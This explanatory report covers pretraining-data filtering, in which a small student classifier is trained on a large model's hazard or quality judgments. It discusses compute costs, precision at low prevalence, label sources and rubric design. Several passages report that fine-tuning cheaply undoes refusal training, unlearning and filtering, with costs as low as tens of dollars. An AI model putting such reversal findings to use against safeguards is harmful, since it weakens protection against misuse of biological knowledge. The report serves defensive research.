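# Distilling language-model hazard judgments into small classifiers for filtering training corpora

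## Why a small classifier stands in for a large judge

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents called the pretraining corpus. Some of these documents contain knowledge that a developer would rather keep out of the model, such as methods for making a virus more transmissible, so the developer has to find and remove them. A large language model or a human expert can recognise such a document but cannot read the whole corpus. One answer is distillation, in which the developer collects the large model's or the expert's judgments on a sample, trains a small classifier that needs little compute to reproduce them, and runs that classifier over everything else. The model or expert that provides the judgments is called the teacher, or judge, and the small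 classifier is called the student.

### The corpus, and why developers filter it

Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits text into before a model processes it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models on about 500 billion tokens of web text from 409,935,485 documents, then on 50 billion more from a mixture richer in science. That corpus is small by current standards; Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion tokens for a single model, more than forty times as many. Yet an expert who spent one minute on each web document in the smaller corpus would need about 3,400 working years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats web-scale data as a persistent obstacle to controlling what goes into a model.

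A document is hazardous here if it contains the knowledge a filter is meant to remove, as defined in a written rubric. Published hazard filters deal mostly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because experiments with truly dangerous material would be dangerous, researchers usually work with proxy knowledge, which is closely related material that is less sensitive and publicly studied. The common benchmark is WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. Its biology part covers topics such as dual-use virology and reverse genetics.

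Developers do try to deal with the problem after training. They train models to refuse, apply "unlearning" methods meant to erase particular knowledge, and place classifiers around the model to screen its inputs and outputs. Anyone who holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can leave off the classifiers and undo most of the rest by fine-tuning, which is a short further round of training on new text. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently defeated earlier safeguards. A developer who has published the weights also cannot recall the copies. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) comes from Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed. It gives a somewhat different reason for filtering, which is that unlearning methods struggle to remove harmful content completely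 without damaging other abilities. In both cases, filtering is attractive because the model never learns the material.

Filtering is difficult because much of the material is dual-use. A paper on how influenza adapts to mammals is useful both to vaccine researchers and to people who want to cause harm, and a filter that removes it withholds it from both groups.

### The workflow

Published filters differ in their details, but the procedure has five steps.

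1. The developer writes a rubric that states what counts as hazardous and how to treat borderline cases. Chen and colleagues call theirs a constitution.
2. The teacher labels a sample of documents. A label may be a plain yes or no, or it may be a soft label, that is, a probability or a graded score. Labels from experts or expert-curated sources are gold labels, and developers treat them as the truth when they score both teacher and student.
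3. The developer trains the student on the labelled sample. The student is often an encoder, a small transformer that turns a text into vectors for classification and does not generate text. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 documents.
4. The developer sets a threshold, the score above which a document goes.
5. The student scans the corpus, and the developer pretrains a model from scratch on what remains, usually topping up the data so that the amount of training stays the same.

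Builders of quality filters such as FineWeb-Edu, which keep educational web pages and discard the rest, follow the same steps with a different rubric.

If the developer stores the student's scores, they can change the threshold without scanning the corpus again. If they change the rubric, the teacher must label examples again, the student must be retrained, and the new student must score the whole corpus. Developers do revise their rubrics as they look at what their filters remove, so they may need the compute for a full pass several times.

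### What it costs to read everything

When a transformer reads a text, it uses each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. One reading, or forward pass, therefore takes about 2 × *P* × *D* operations, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Training takes more because it also involves working out how to adjust every parameter. The usual rule of thumb for training is 6 × *P* × *D*, but O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 × *P* × *D* on their own runs, mainly because they recomputed intermediate results to save memory.

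A judge the size of the Llama model that labelled part of the sample has 70 billion parameters, 175 times as many as an encoder with 0.4 billion. Either model would have to read all 550 billion training tokens to filter the whole corpus.

| Job | Calculation | Operations | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model | 8.32 × 6.86 × 10⁹ × 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 3.14 × 10²² | 100% |
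| 70-billion-parameter judge reads everything | 2 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 7.7 × 10²² | 245% |
| 0.4-billion-parameter encoder reads everything | 2 × 4 × 10⁸ × 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.4% |

Filtering the corpus with the judge would have taken about two and a half times as much compute as training the model. That is probably an underestimate, since the judge must also process the rubric with each document and write a verdict. The documents average only about 1,200 tokens, so a long rubric could add a good deal of compute, although caching would save part of it.

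The number of tokens appears in every row, so it cancels out of the comparison, leaving the size of the judge relative to the size of the model in training. By the rule of thumb for training, running a judge takes as much compute as the training run when the judge has three times as many parameters as the trained model. A 70-billion-parameter judge would have almost exactly this ratio to Beam, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters on any one token. Running that judge on Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly what pretraining on them took by the same rule. For a dense model ten times the size of its judge, judging would take only about 3 percent of the training compute, and saving compute would be a much weaker reason to use a small classifier. But the developer of such a model would presumably also want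 a stronger judge, and would have to run it on the raw pool of documents, which is larger than the curated corpus.

Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion at a well-funded company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with the rubric, looked like their best classifier, but they judged it too expensive to run over the entire corpus. They instead used a fine-tuned model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, itself one of Anthropic's small models.

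O'Brien and colleagues report how much compute they used to filter a corpus with a keyword list and a student encoder. The most compute-intensive configuration took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83 percent of training compute. About two thirds of those operations went to labelling documents and generating training text with large models, and around 2 percent went to training the encoder. Scanning the corpus took less than a third, in part because the keyword list had already cleared more than nine in ten documents, so the encoder didn't have to process them.

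Operation counts understate how long filtering takes, however. The end-to-end filtering run used 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 GPU-hours, while training the model took roughly 15,600. Filtering therefore took about 18 percent as much GPU time as training, compared with 1 percent by operation count. Small models tend to leave GPUs partly idle, and the keyword search runs on ordinary processors, so better engineering could probably close much of the gap. A developer budgeting for filtering should still consider both figures.

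### Measuring a filter

Four counts describe what a student does at a given threshold: hazardous documents it flags, hazardous documents it misses, harmless documents it flags, and harmless documents it passes. The standard measures are ratios computed from these counts.

- Recall is the share of truly hazardous documents that the student flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged documents that are truly hazardous.
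- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the student flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.
- Prevalence is the share of documents in the corpus that are truly hazardous. It belongs to the corpus and not to the student.

Lowering the classifier's threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The best threshold depends on whether the developer considers it worse to keep a hazardous document or to discard a harmless one.

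Recall and the false-positive rate each concern one kind of document, so neither depends on how many of the other kind there are. Precision mixes the two. Take a corpus of *N* documents. The hazardous ones number prevalence × *N*, and the student flags a share of them equal to its recall. The harmless ones number (1 − prevalence) × *N*, and the student flags a share of them equal to its false-positive rate. Divide the hazardous flags by all the flags and *N* drops out:

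precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

On a test set that is half hazardous and half harmless, a student with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate has a precision of 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.005), or 99 percent, and an F1 of about 0.97. If only one document in a thousand is hazardous, the same student's precision falls to 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or under 9 percent.

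| Prevalence | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 0.97 |
| 1 in 10 | 91.3% | 0.93 |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 0.65 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 0.16 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.02 |

In a corpus of 410 million documents, one in a thousand of them hazardous, this student would catch about 390,000 hazardous documents, miss about 20,000, and discard about 4.1 million harmless ones. In total, it would remove 1.1 percent of the corpus. The developer would hardly notice the loss of 4.1 million harmless documents drawn at random, but the false positives are likely to be concentrated in the neighbouring sciences, because a student confuses hazardous virology with ordinary virology far more often than with recipes. To raise precision to one half at the same recall, the developer would have to reduce the false-positive rate to about one in a thousand. At that rate, an ordinary test set of a few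 thousand harmless documents would contain only a handful of errors from which to estimate it.

O'Brien and colleagues scored their keyword list on two test sets and found recall of 98 percent on both, but precision of 58 percent on the first and 44 percent on the second. The second set contained the first, plus web documents that the keyword list had already flagged and a large model had labelled. Every harmless document among these additions therefore counted as a false positive, so the fall in precision reflects how the researchers assembled the test. More than a third of the documents in each set were hazardous, far more than one would expect in a web crawl, where the list flagged 8.4 percent of all documents, including harmless ones. An F1 score is therefore close to meaningless as a forecast of what a filter will do to a corpus unless it is reported with the prevalence of hazardous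 documents in the test set.

### Where labels come from, and what agreement with them is worth

The labels that train and test a student come from three kinds of source, and a high score means something different for each.

A large model can judge real documents. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B judge about 75,000 pages from their web corpus. This method produces plenty of labels for the kind of text the student will classify, but the labels include the judge's mistakes. These mistakes, called label noise, may be random or systematic. For example, a judge may flag every text that mentions anthrax, and a student can learn a systematic error like this as readily as it learns the rubric.

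Experts can supply the labels. The WMDP benchmark includes 24,453 biology papers that contain proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used these expert-curated sets as their gold labels. Expert time is scarce, so collections like this tend to be narrow. This one consists almost entirely of scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear on the web in a lecture transcript or an exam.

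A developer can also use a model to generate labelled text. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer harmless science questions, and a version of the same model without refusal training to answer WMDP questions. Each text's label comes from the instruction that produced it, so the text doesn't need to be judged. This method is cheap and lets the developer choose any balance of classes, but a model's answer to an exam question may not resemble a hazardous web page.

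A student's fidelity and accuracy therefore need to be measured separately. Fidelity is how closely the student's judgments match the teacher's, and accuracy is how closely they match the truth, which is usually approximated with gold labels. If a teacher is right on 90 percent of documents and the student agrees with it on 95 percent, the student's accuracy may be anywhere between 85 and 95 percent, depending on whether they disagree where the teacher was right or where it was wrong. A student can therefore be more accurate than its teacher, while a student with perfect fidelity repeats all of the teacher's errors. Testing the student only on held-out labels from the same teacher measures fidelity, even if the score is reported as accuracy.

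In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the judge with the higher test score was not the better filter. On the generated documents, their prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 of 0.96 and the small fine-tuned classifier 0.94. Both scores measure agreement with the generated labels, not how closely the two classifiers agree with each other. When the team pretrained models on filtered data, the small classifier alone worked well, but a two-step filter that combined it with the prompted Sonnet slightly raised the model's score on harmful questions. The team suggest this was due to distribution shift, a difference between the documents used to test a classifier and those in the corpus. They also suspect that a prompt captures a nuanced definition of harm less well than labelled examples do.

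### Practice and claims in 2026

Some form of training-data filtering is now common. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models and cites Google DeepMind's Gemma among the production models that use it. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research institute GovAI, counts it among five current practices. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already listed it as a common measure. It is much less clear how many developers train a small classifier on a large judge's labels, because "filtering" can equally mean dropping whole websites or matching keywords.

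*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available for open-weight models, but concedes that researchers have yet to establish which training content produces which capabilities. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports that filtering resists adversarial fine-tuning over ten times better than defences added after training. That figure comes from experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, so the report adds no separate evidence. The filtered models in those experiments withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, but they could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt. Chen and colleagues report a smaller effect in a test with no attacker. Accuracy on harmful questions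 fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which removes a third of the margin above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them also at the UK institute, published a less encouraging result in October 2026. They trained protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences as ordinary language models learn from text, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters, filtering reduced the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins but not in other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed families restored performance. The cost rose with model size, but even the largest model needed no more than about $80 of computing. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that, for open-weight biological models whose missing data is public, filtering slows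 or deters an adversary but does not block one.

Filtering text is an order of magnitude more durable than rival methods, but it is still cheap to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single 10,000-step attack on O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost about 50 dollars, if the attacker already has suitable documents and the skill to use them. A student classifier's mistakes cannot explain the protein result, because the researchers identified viral proteins from the taxonomy in a public database instead of using a student. In their strictest setting, they also removed close relatives from other organisms. A better classifier can reduce what a model learns from its corpus, but it cannot stop someone else from training the model on what was removed.

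## What quality filters established

Before the hazard filters of 2025, developers had used the same method on larger corpora to select the web pages most worth training on. They published these quality classifiers and their costs and repeated one another's experiments, so much of the evidence on how distilled filters behave comes from their work.

Quality classifiers were in use before they were trained on language-model judgments. To filter web text for GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier on Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. People chose these examples of good text, and no language model rated individual pages. By 2024, Meta (for Llama 3) and Microsoft (for Phi-3) were using classifiers trained on a language model's output to find educational pages, but neither company released its corpus.

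### FineWeb-Edu step by step

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested the method publicly on a large scale in *The FineWeb Datasets*. The team, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, had assembled FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used the method to extract FineWeb's educational pages, which became FineWeb-Edu.

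Penedo and colleagues drew 460,000 pages at random from one snapshot and had Llama 3 70B score each page from 0 to 5 for educational value. They used an additive rubric, in which the model considers one criterion at a time and adds to the score. This format worked better than the others they tried. They told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school teaching, since it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

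The student uses an existing encoder with about 110 million parameters to turn the page into a vector *x*, and a linear regression to turn the vector into a score, *w* · *x* + *b*. The team froze the encoder and trained only the weights *w* and the constant *b* on 410,000 of Llama's scores. They used the other 50,000 to choose between versions of the student.

To set the threshold, the FineWeb team rounded the student classifier's scores to whole numbers and trained language models on data filtered at different cut-offs. A minimum score of 3 gave the best trade-off between performance on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and performance on others such as HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense. That threshold kept 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of FineWeb. Scoring the full corpus took 6,000 H100 GPU hours, while training the small models used to test the team's design choices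 took about 80,000.

A 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, while the same model trained on FineWeb scored 33 percent. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 57 percent and the FineWeb model scored 46 percent.

Penedo and colleagues report an F1 of 82 percent for the student on the held-out pages. They treated Llama's scores as the truth, so this measures the student's fidelity to Llama. The documentation released with the student, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, cross-tabulates the two models' scores on 46,867 held-out pages. Llama gave 9.3 percent of these pages a score of 3 or more. The student found 62 percent of them, and 76 percent of the pages it selected had a Llama score of 3 or more. That gives an F1 of 68 percent for the educational pages, well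 below the reported figure. The reported figure is probably an average over both classes, since the F1 for the rejected pages is 97 percent and the mean of the two is just under 83.

| Llama's score | Pages | Share the student scored 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,694 | 0% |
| 1 | 26,512 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 10,322 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 3,407 | 55% |
| 4 | 807 | 87% |
| 5 | 125 | 86% |

Most of the student's errors were close to the threshold. It gave a 2 to 96 percent of the pages it wrongly rejected, and Llama had given a 2 to 92 percent of the pages the student wrongly kept. Hugging Face attributes the errors mostly to noise in Llama's scores. The student also scored the best pages too low. Of the 125 pages that Llama gave a 5, it gave only one a 5, probably because it was a regression fitted mainly to ones and twos, and predicting the rare fives correctly would have reduced its error very little.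 Although the student missed well over a third of the pages it was supposed to keep, filtering with it still produced one of the best open corpora of its time.

### A filter that learned from examples

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reached a comparable result without a language-model judge. It introduced a data-selection benchmark in which all participants filter the same pool of web text and train the same model on what they keep, so only the data differ. The main score, CORE, averages 22 tasks on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy.

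The best quality filter in DataComp-LM was a fastText classifier, a very small model that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words as features. Its training set had about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half random web pages. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data reached a CORE score of 30.2, compared with 27.5 for the pool without a quality filter and 28.6 when a prompted language model was used to classify each document as helpful or not.

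Li and colleagues used the language model's judgments directly instead of training a small classifier on them, so their comparison did not test a distilled judge and should not be taken as evidence against large judges. It does show that a small classifier can outperform a large model's direct judgments, at least when the aim is to raise benchmark scores. A better prompt or a stronger model might have narrowed the gap. Their own filter also relied on a large model, but to write training examples rather than to grade pages. Most of the text in its positive examples consists of conversations with GPT-4.

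The choice of examples made more difference than the choice of method. At 7 billion parameters, replacing the positive examples with Wikipedia lowered the CORE score from 41.0 to 35.7, with the classifier and the share of pages kept unchanged. That drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst filters in the comparison at 1.4 billion parameters. In that comparison, a linear classifier on frozen embeddings, the same form as FineWeb-Edu's student, scored 27.2, slightly worse than no quality filter. Li and colleagues trained this classifier on positive and negative examples too, so its result is only weak evidence about how well Llama's graded scores work as labels.

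A fair comparison of a filter distilled from a language model's judgments with one trained on chosen examples requires running both on the same pool of text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1-billion-parameter models and found average scores of 51.6 without a quality filter, 54.2 with FineWeb-Edu's distilled filter and 55.1 with the fastText filter, which was trained on chosen examples. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) used 8-billion-parameter models and found the opposite order, with averages of 59.0 for FineWeb-Edu's filter and 58.4 for fastText. The two papers averaged over somewhat different tasks, so only the order of the filters can be compared between them. On this evidence, neither source of labels is clearly better for quality filtering.

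The two filters show that classifiers can improve a model by about the same amount while choosing mostly different pages. Su and colleagues applied both to one Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one filter rated highly, only 10 percent were rated highly by both.

### Several classifiers and many labels

Su and colleagues at NVIDIA combined classifiers because of this disagreement. They had two other models, Mixtral 8x22B and Nemotron-4 340B, score the same 460,000 pages that Llama had scored for FineWeb-Edu, and trained a student of the same design on each set of scores. Their third classifier was the fastText filter. They ranked all documents by each classifier, divided each ranking into 20 buckets of about 5 percent, and gave every document the highest of its three bucket numbers, so a high rank from one classifier is enough for a document to count as good.

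| Filter | Share rated high quality | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's student (Llama 3 70B) | 8% | 59.0 |
| Same design, Mixtral 8x22B as teacher | 9% | 58.1 |
| Same design, Nemotron-4 340B as teacher | 14% | 58.0 |
| fastText | 11% | 58.4 |
| Mixtral, Nemotron and fastText combined | 25% | 59.4 |

The combination labelled two to three times as much text high quality, with no loss in benchmark scores. The first three rows also allow a rare comparison of teachers, because the pages and the student's design stay the same. The largest teacher brought no advantage, and differences of a point or less could easily be noise. Su and colleagues chose each student by its F1 on held-out labels but judged the filters by the models trained on the filtered text, so we can't tell which student copied its teacher best. They left FineWeb-Edu's student out of the combination because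 of the licence on labels from Llama 3.

For the WebOrganizer project, Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. Their teacher, Llama 3.1 405B, needed too much compute to label millions of pages, so they trained students with 140 million parameters each in two stages. The students learned first from a million labels by the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and then from 80,000 by the 405B model. These were soft labels, which give a probability for each of the 24 categories. The first stage made the students more accurate.

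In *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), the company Essential AI describes a student model that assigns twelve attributes at once, including subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and technical correctness. The teacher, Qwen2.5-32B, labelled 104.6 million documents. The student, which has 0.5 billion parameters, trained on part of these and then labelled 23.6 billion documents in about 90,000 GPU-hours. At the speeds Essential AI measured, the teacher would have needed around 4.7 million GPU-hours. The student was 50 times faster than the teacher, but its smaller size accounts for only a factor of 3.6. Shortening the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 contributed a factor of ten, and leaving out the prompt, which the trained student no longer needed, contributed a factor of 1.4. A developer whose distilled student writes long answers would therefore lose most of the speedup.

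Essential AI measured agreement with a variant of Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On 2,017 random pages, the teacher's average kappa was 0.74 and the student's 0.71, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Essential AI measured each model's agreement with two outside judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than the student's agreement with its teacher. If the student had copied its teacher on every page, the two would have identical scores on every attribute, but their scores differ widely on some. On whether a page contains debris from text extraction, kappa fell from 0.74 for the teacher to 0.27 for the student, while on depth of reasoning it rose from 0.67 to 0.87. Neither change is visible in the averages. A hazard rubric may also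 combine several criteria, such as whether a document concerns a dangerous pathogen and whether it gives usable detail, and a student could lose almost all agreement on one of them while its overall agreement still looked good.

### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

FineWeb-Edu, DataComp-LM and Nemotron-CC all date from 2024, and the models behind their labels are long out of date, but the recipe is still in use. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) followed it closely for a German-first model meant to run on phones. Mistral Small 24B scored 1.4 million documents from 0 to 5, and a linear regression on the same family of embeddings was trained to reproduce the scores. The team set the threshold at 2 because models trained on pages that scored 3 or more did no better. NVIDIA's data-curation software includes a ready-made classifier trained on FineWeb-Edu's text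 samples with labels from Mixtral 8x22B.

Developers have become less willing to discard 90% of web text with one classifier, because long training runs need more text than that leaves. IBM's *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) paired the DataComp-LM classifier with a second fastText model. Most of the second model's positive examples were synthetic textbooks and articles, and the rest were web pages that Mixtral had scored at 4 or more. *GneissWeb* also added filters for readability and unusual text, with thresholds that vary by subject, and kept 10 of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on the result scored an average of 2.7 percentage points higher than models trained on FineWeb.

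### Why hazards are a harder case

The work on quality filters is strong evidence that a small student model can apply a large model's judgments to trillions of tokens with a tolerable amount of compute, but much weaker evidence that the student will catch dangerous documents.

Hazardous documents are usually rarer than the pages a quality filter is trained to find. Llama gave about one page in eleven a score of 3 or more, so a random sample of 460,000 pages would contain about 43,000 positive examples. If one document in 10,000 were hazardous, a sample of the same size would contain 46. Penedo and colleagues could therefore get enough positive examples by labeling random pages, but the developer of a hazard filter usually can't.

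A classifier can still work when its target is rare. Mathematics makes up less than 0.5 percent of the crawl that Essential AI labelled. The company tested whether its labels could find pages from 42 websites that people had judged to be at least 90 percent mathematical. The teacher's subject label found 98.0 percent of those pages while selecting only 0.5 percent of the corpus, whereas a simple fastText classifier had to select 48 percent of the corpus to match that recall. The student's recall on maths and code pages stayed within about 1 percent of the teacher's. These results are encouraging for finding rare hazards, but finding mathematics is easier than separating hazardous pages from harmless ones within a subject such as virology. Mathematics is a whole subject, and the test pages came from dedicated websites, which are its plainest examples.

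Benchmark gains are weak evidence that a quality filter can distinguish between pages on the same topic. Wettig and colleagues measured how FineWeb-Edu's filter had changed the mixture of topics and formats in a corpus. When they reproduced that mixture with pages picked at random within each category, they recovered 84 percent of the filter's average gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from taking more pages on science or history and fewer on entertainment, which a small classifier could do without judging individual pages well. The fastText filter depended more on the individual page, since its mixture alone recovered only 35 percent of the gain. A hazard filter that worked mainly by topic would remove ordinary virology along with the dangerous kind.

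Missed documents also matter more in hazard filtering than in quality filtering. When FineWeb-Edu's student missed 38 percent of the educational pages, the developer lost some good text but had plenty more. A hazard filter with the same recall would leave 38 percent of the hazardous documents in the corpus. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also remove more harmless text. In the held-out scores, selecting every page the student scored at 2 or more would have found 98 percent of the pages that Llama scored at 3 or more. But it would have selected 31 percent of all pages instead of 7.5 percent, and precision would have fallen from 76 to 29 percent. Few developers would discard nearly a third of a corpus to remove a class that makes up a tenth of it.

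The student's recall was 55 percent for pages that Llama scored at exactly 3, and about 87 percent for those with a 4 or 5. If a hazard rubric were graded by severity, a student's misses might also cluster among the mildest documents, and recall at the threshold would then understate how well it catches the more dangerous ones. But the student still rejected 18 of the 125 pages with the top score, and a miss rate of one in seven may be too high for the most dangerous material.

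Quality filters can also be tested directly by training a model on the filtered data and checking whether its evaluation scores improve. This takes little compute because small models are enough. Li and colleagues ranked ten selection methods using models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model, and the small models' results correlated with the large model's at 0.84 to 0.98. Su and colleagues tested each bucket of quality scores separately by continuing to train a partly trained model on data from that bucket.

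A hazard filter succeeds when the model fails to learn something, which is harder to observe than the improvement a quality filter aims for. A small model may know too little about dangerous biology for filtering to have a visible effect. Even on the general questions of MMLU, the unfiltered 1-billion-parameter model that Wettig and colleagues trained scored 30.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Anthropic's filtering experiment had only slightly more room to show an effect. The developer must also check that a lower score reflects missing hazardous knowledge rather than a generally weaker model.

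Without quick feedback from benchmarks, a hazard filter depends far more on its labels. Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality were of limited use in picking good training data, but they could ignore those judgments and follow the benchmarks. A hazard filter's rubric defines what must be removed, whereas a quality filter's rubric is only a means to better scores, so the student classifier can depart from it if scores improve.

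Many developers will run both a quality filter and a hazard filter, and the order affects the hazard filter's task. FineWeb-Edu's filter and the fastText filter both increase the share of academic writing and of pages on science, technology and health. Hazardous documents are therefore probably more common in a quality-filtered corpus than in the raw crawl. Higher prevalence improves precision if the hazard filter's error rates stay the same. They may change, though, because more of the harmless documents now come from the sciences, where they are hardest for a student classifier to separate from hazardous ones. A developer who estimates a hazard filter's precision on the raw crawl could therefore overestimate or underestimate its precision on the quality-filtered corpus.

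## Making the labels: rubrics, judges, experts and generated text

A teacher can label consistently only if the rubric settles questions that a person would otherwise decide case by case, such as whether a news report about an anthrax attack counts as hazardous, or whether one dangerous paragraph justifies removing a whole textbook. Developers have answered these questions quite differently, and the student learns their answers from the labels.

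### From a definition to a score

The simplest rubric has two possible answers, yes and no. O'Brien and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a list of categories of biothreat proxy knowledge and told it to answer 1 if a document matched any point on the list, to answer 1 in borderline cases, and to lean towards 1 for technical text about COVID. These instructions bias the labels towards recall. If the filter later removes too much, the developer can raise the student's threshold, but yes-or-no labels don't record which documents were borderline, so the student isn't directly trained to score them lower than clear matches.

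A graded rubric keeps that information. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) had a model score web pages from 0 to 5 for harmful content in general, from hate speech to terrorism. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reuses those levels with a smaller judge, Qwen 3 8B, which has to assign the highest level that applies rather than add up points. FineWeb-Edu's rubric for educational value added up points, which makes sense for quality because a page can be good in several respects at once. Using the highest level is better for hazards, because an additive rubric would give few points to a page with complete instructions for one dangerous step and nothing else objectionable.

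Researchers disagree about how fine the scale should be. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that people and models agree best on a scale from 0 to 5. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate about 500 sentences for toxicity and another 500 for sentiment, and compared their ratings with the human averages. Ratings on scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 were slightly closer to the human averages than ratings on scales of 1 to 7 and −3 to 3, with an average error of 0.44 points instead of 0.55 when all scores were converted to the seven-point scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not test a scale from 0 to 5. On the scale from −3 to 3, the models rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they read zero as "neutral" and not as the midpoint.

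Describing each level seems to matter more than the number of levels, at least when the concept is contestable. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does but can compare any number of raters. For toxicity, alpha between the models and the human average rose from 0.910 with a bare instruction to 0.941 with a long prompt that described the levels and gave examples. Some of that gain came from correcting the inflated scores on the −3 to 3 scale. For sentiment, which people agree on more easily, the longer prompt made almost no difference. A hazard rubric is presumably closer to the toxicity case.

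Many developers also ask the judge for a reason. Maini and colleagues requested a brief justification with each score, such as "financial advice" or "terrorism", and say that it improved the scoring. A language model writes from left to right, so a reason can influence the score only if it comes first. The output format in *Follow the Gradient* puts the score first, so the reason can't improve it, though it still lets the developer sort flagged documents by cause. O'Brien and colleagues asked for the answer alone, which takes the least compute. It is unclear how much reasoning a modern judge needs. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff lowered the models' reasoning effort from medium to low in a different task, marking answers right or wrong, neither the accuracy nor the kind of error changed. But those models were given the correct answer, which a judge of hazardous documents doesn't have.

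Finally, the rubric has to specify what a label applies to. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) point out that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. If one such passage is enough to flag a document, the filter also removes the harmless text around it, but if the judge weighs the document as a whole, a short hazardous protocol in a long review article may get through.

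### Discussing a harm and promoting it

The rubric in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) classifies pages by the kind of harm they involve and how they treat it. It covers five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Within each category, a page is safe, topical or toxic. A topical page discusses the harm neutrally or critically, as an encyclopaedia article on the history of riots does, while a toxic page promotes the harm or helps people do it.

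By one count, 3.9 percent of a sample of FineWeb pages were toxic and another 10.6 percent were topical, meaning they covered the same subjects without being toxic. A filter that removed both groups would discard nearly four times as many pages as one that removed only the toxic ones, and the additional pages lost would include news reporting, health advice and scholarship.

To build a judge, the team started from a million random web pages and used a deliberately over-inclusive prompt to cut them to about 50,000 candidates. From these they drew 491 pages spread across the harms, including some unrelated pages. Two in-house experts, each with more than five years' experience of harmful content, labelled the pages independently, then discussed their disagreements to refine the guidelines. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77. The team then revised a prompt for GPT-4o, with worked examples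 and step-by-step reasoning, to bring its labels closer to the experts'. On the toxic label, the final prompt reached a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.83. These scores may be slightly inflated because the team used the expert-labelled set to guide the revisions.

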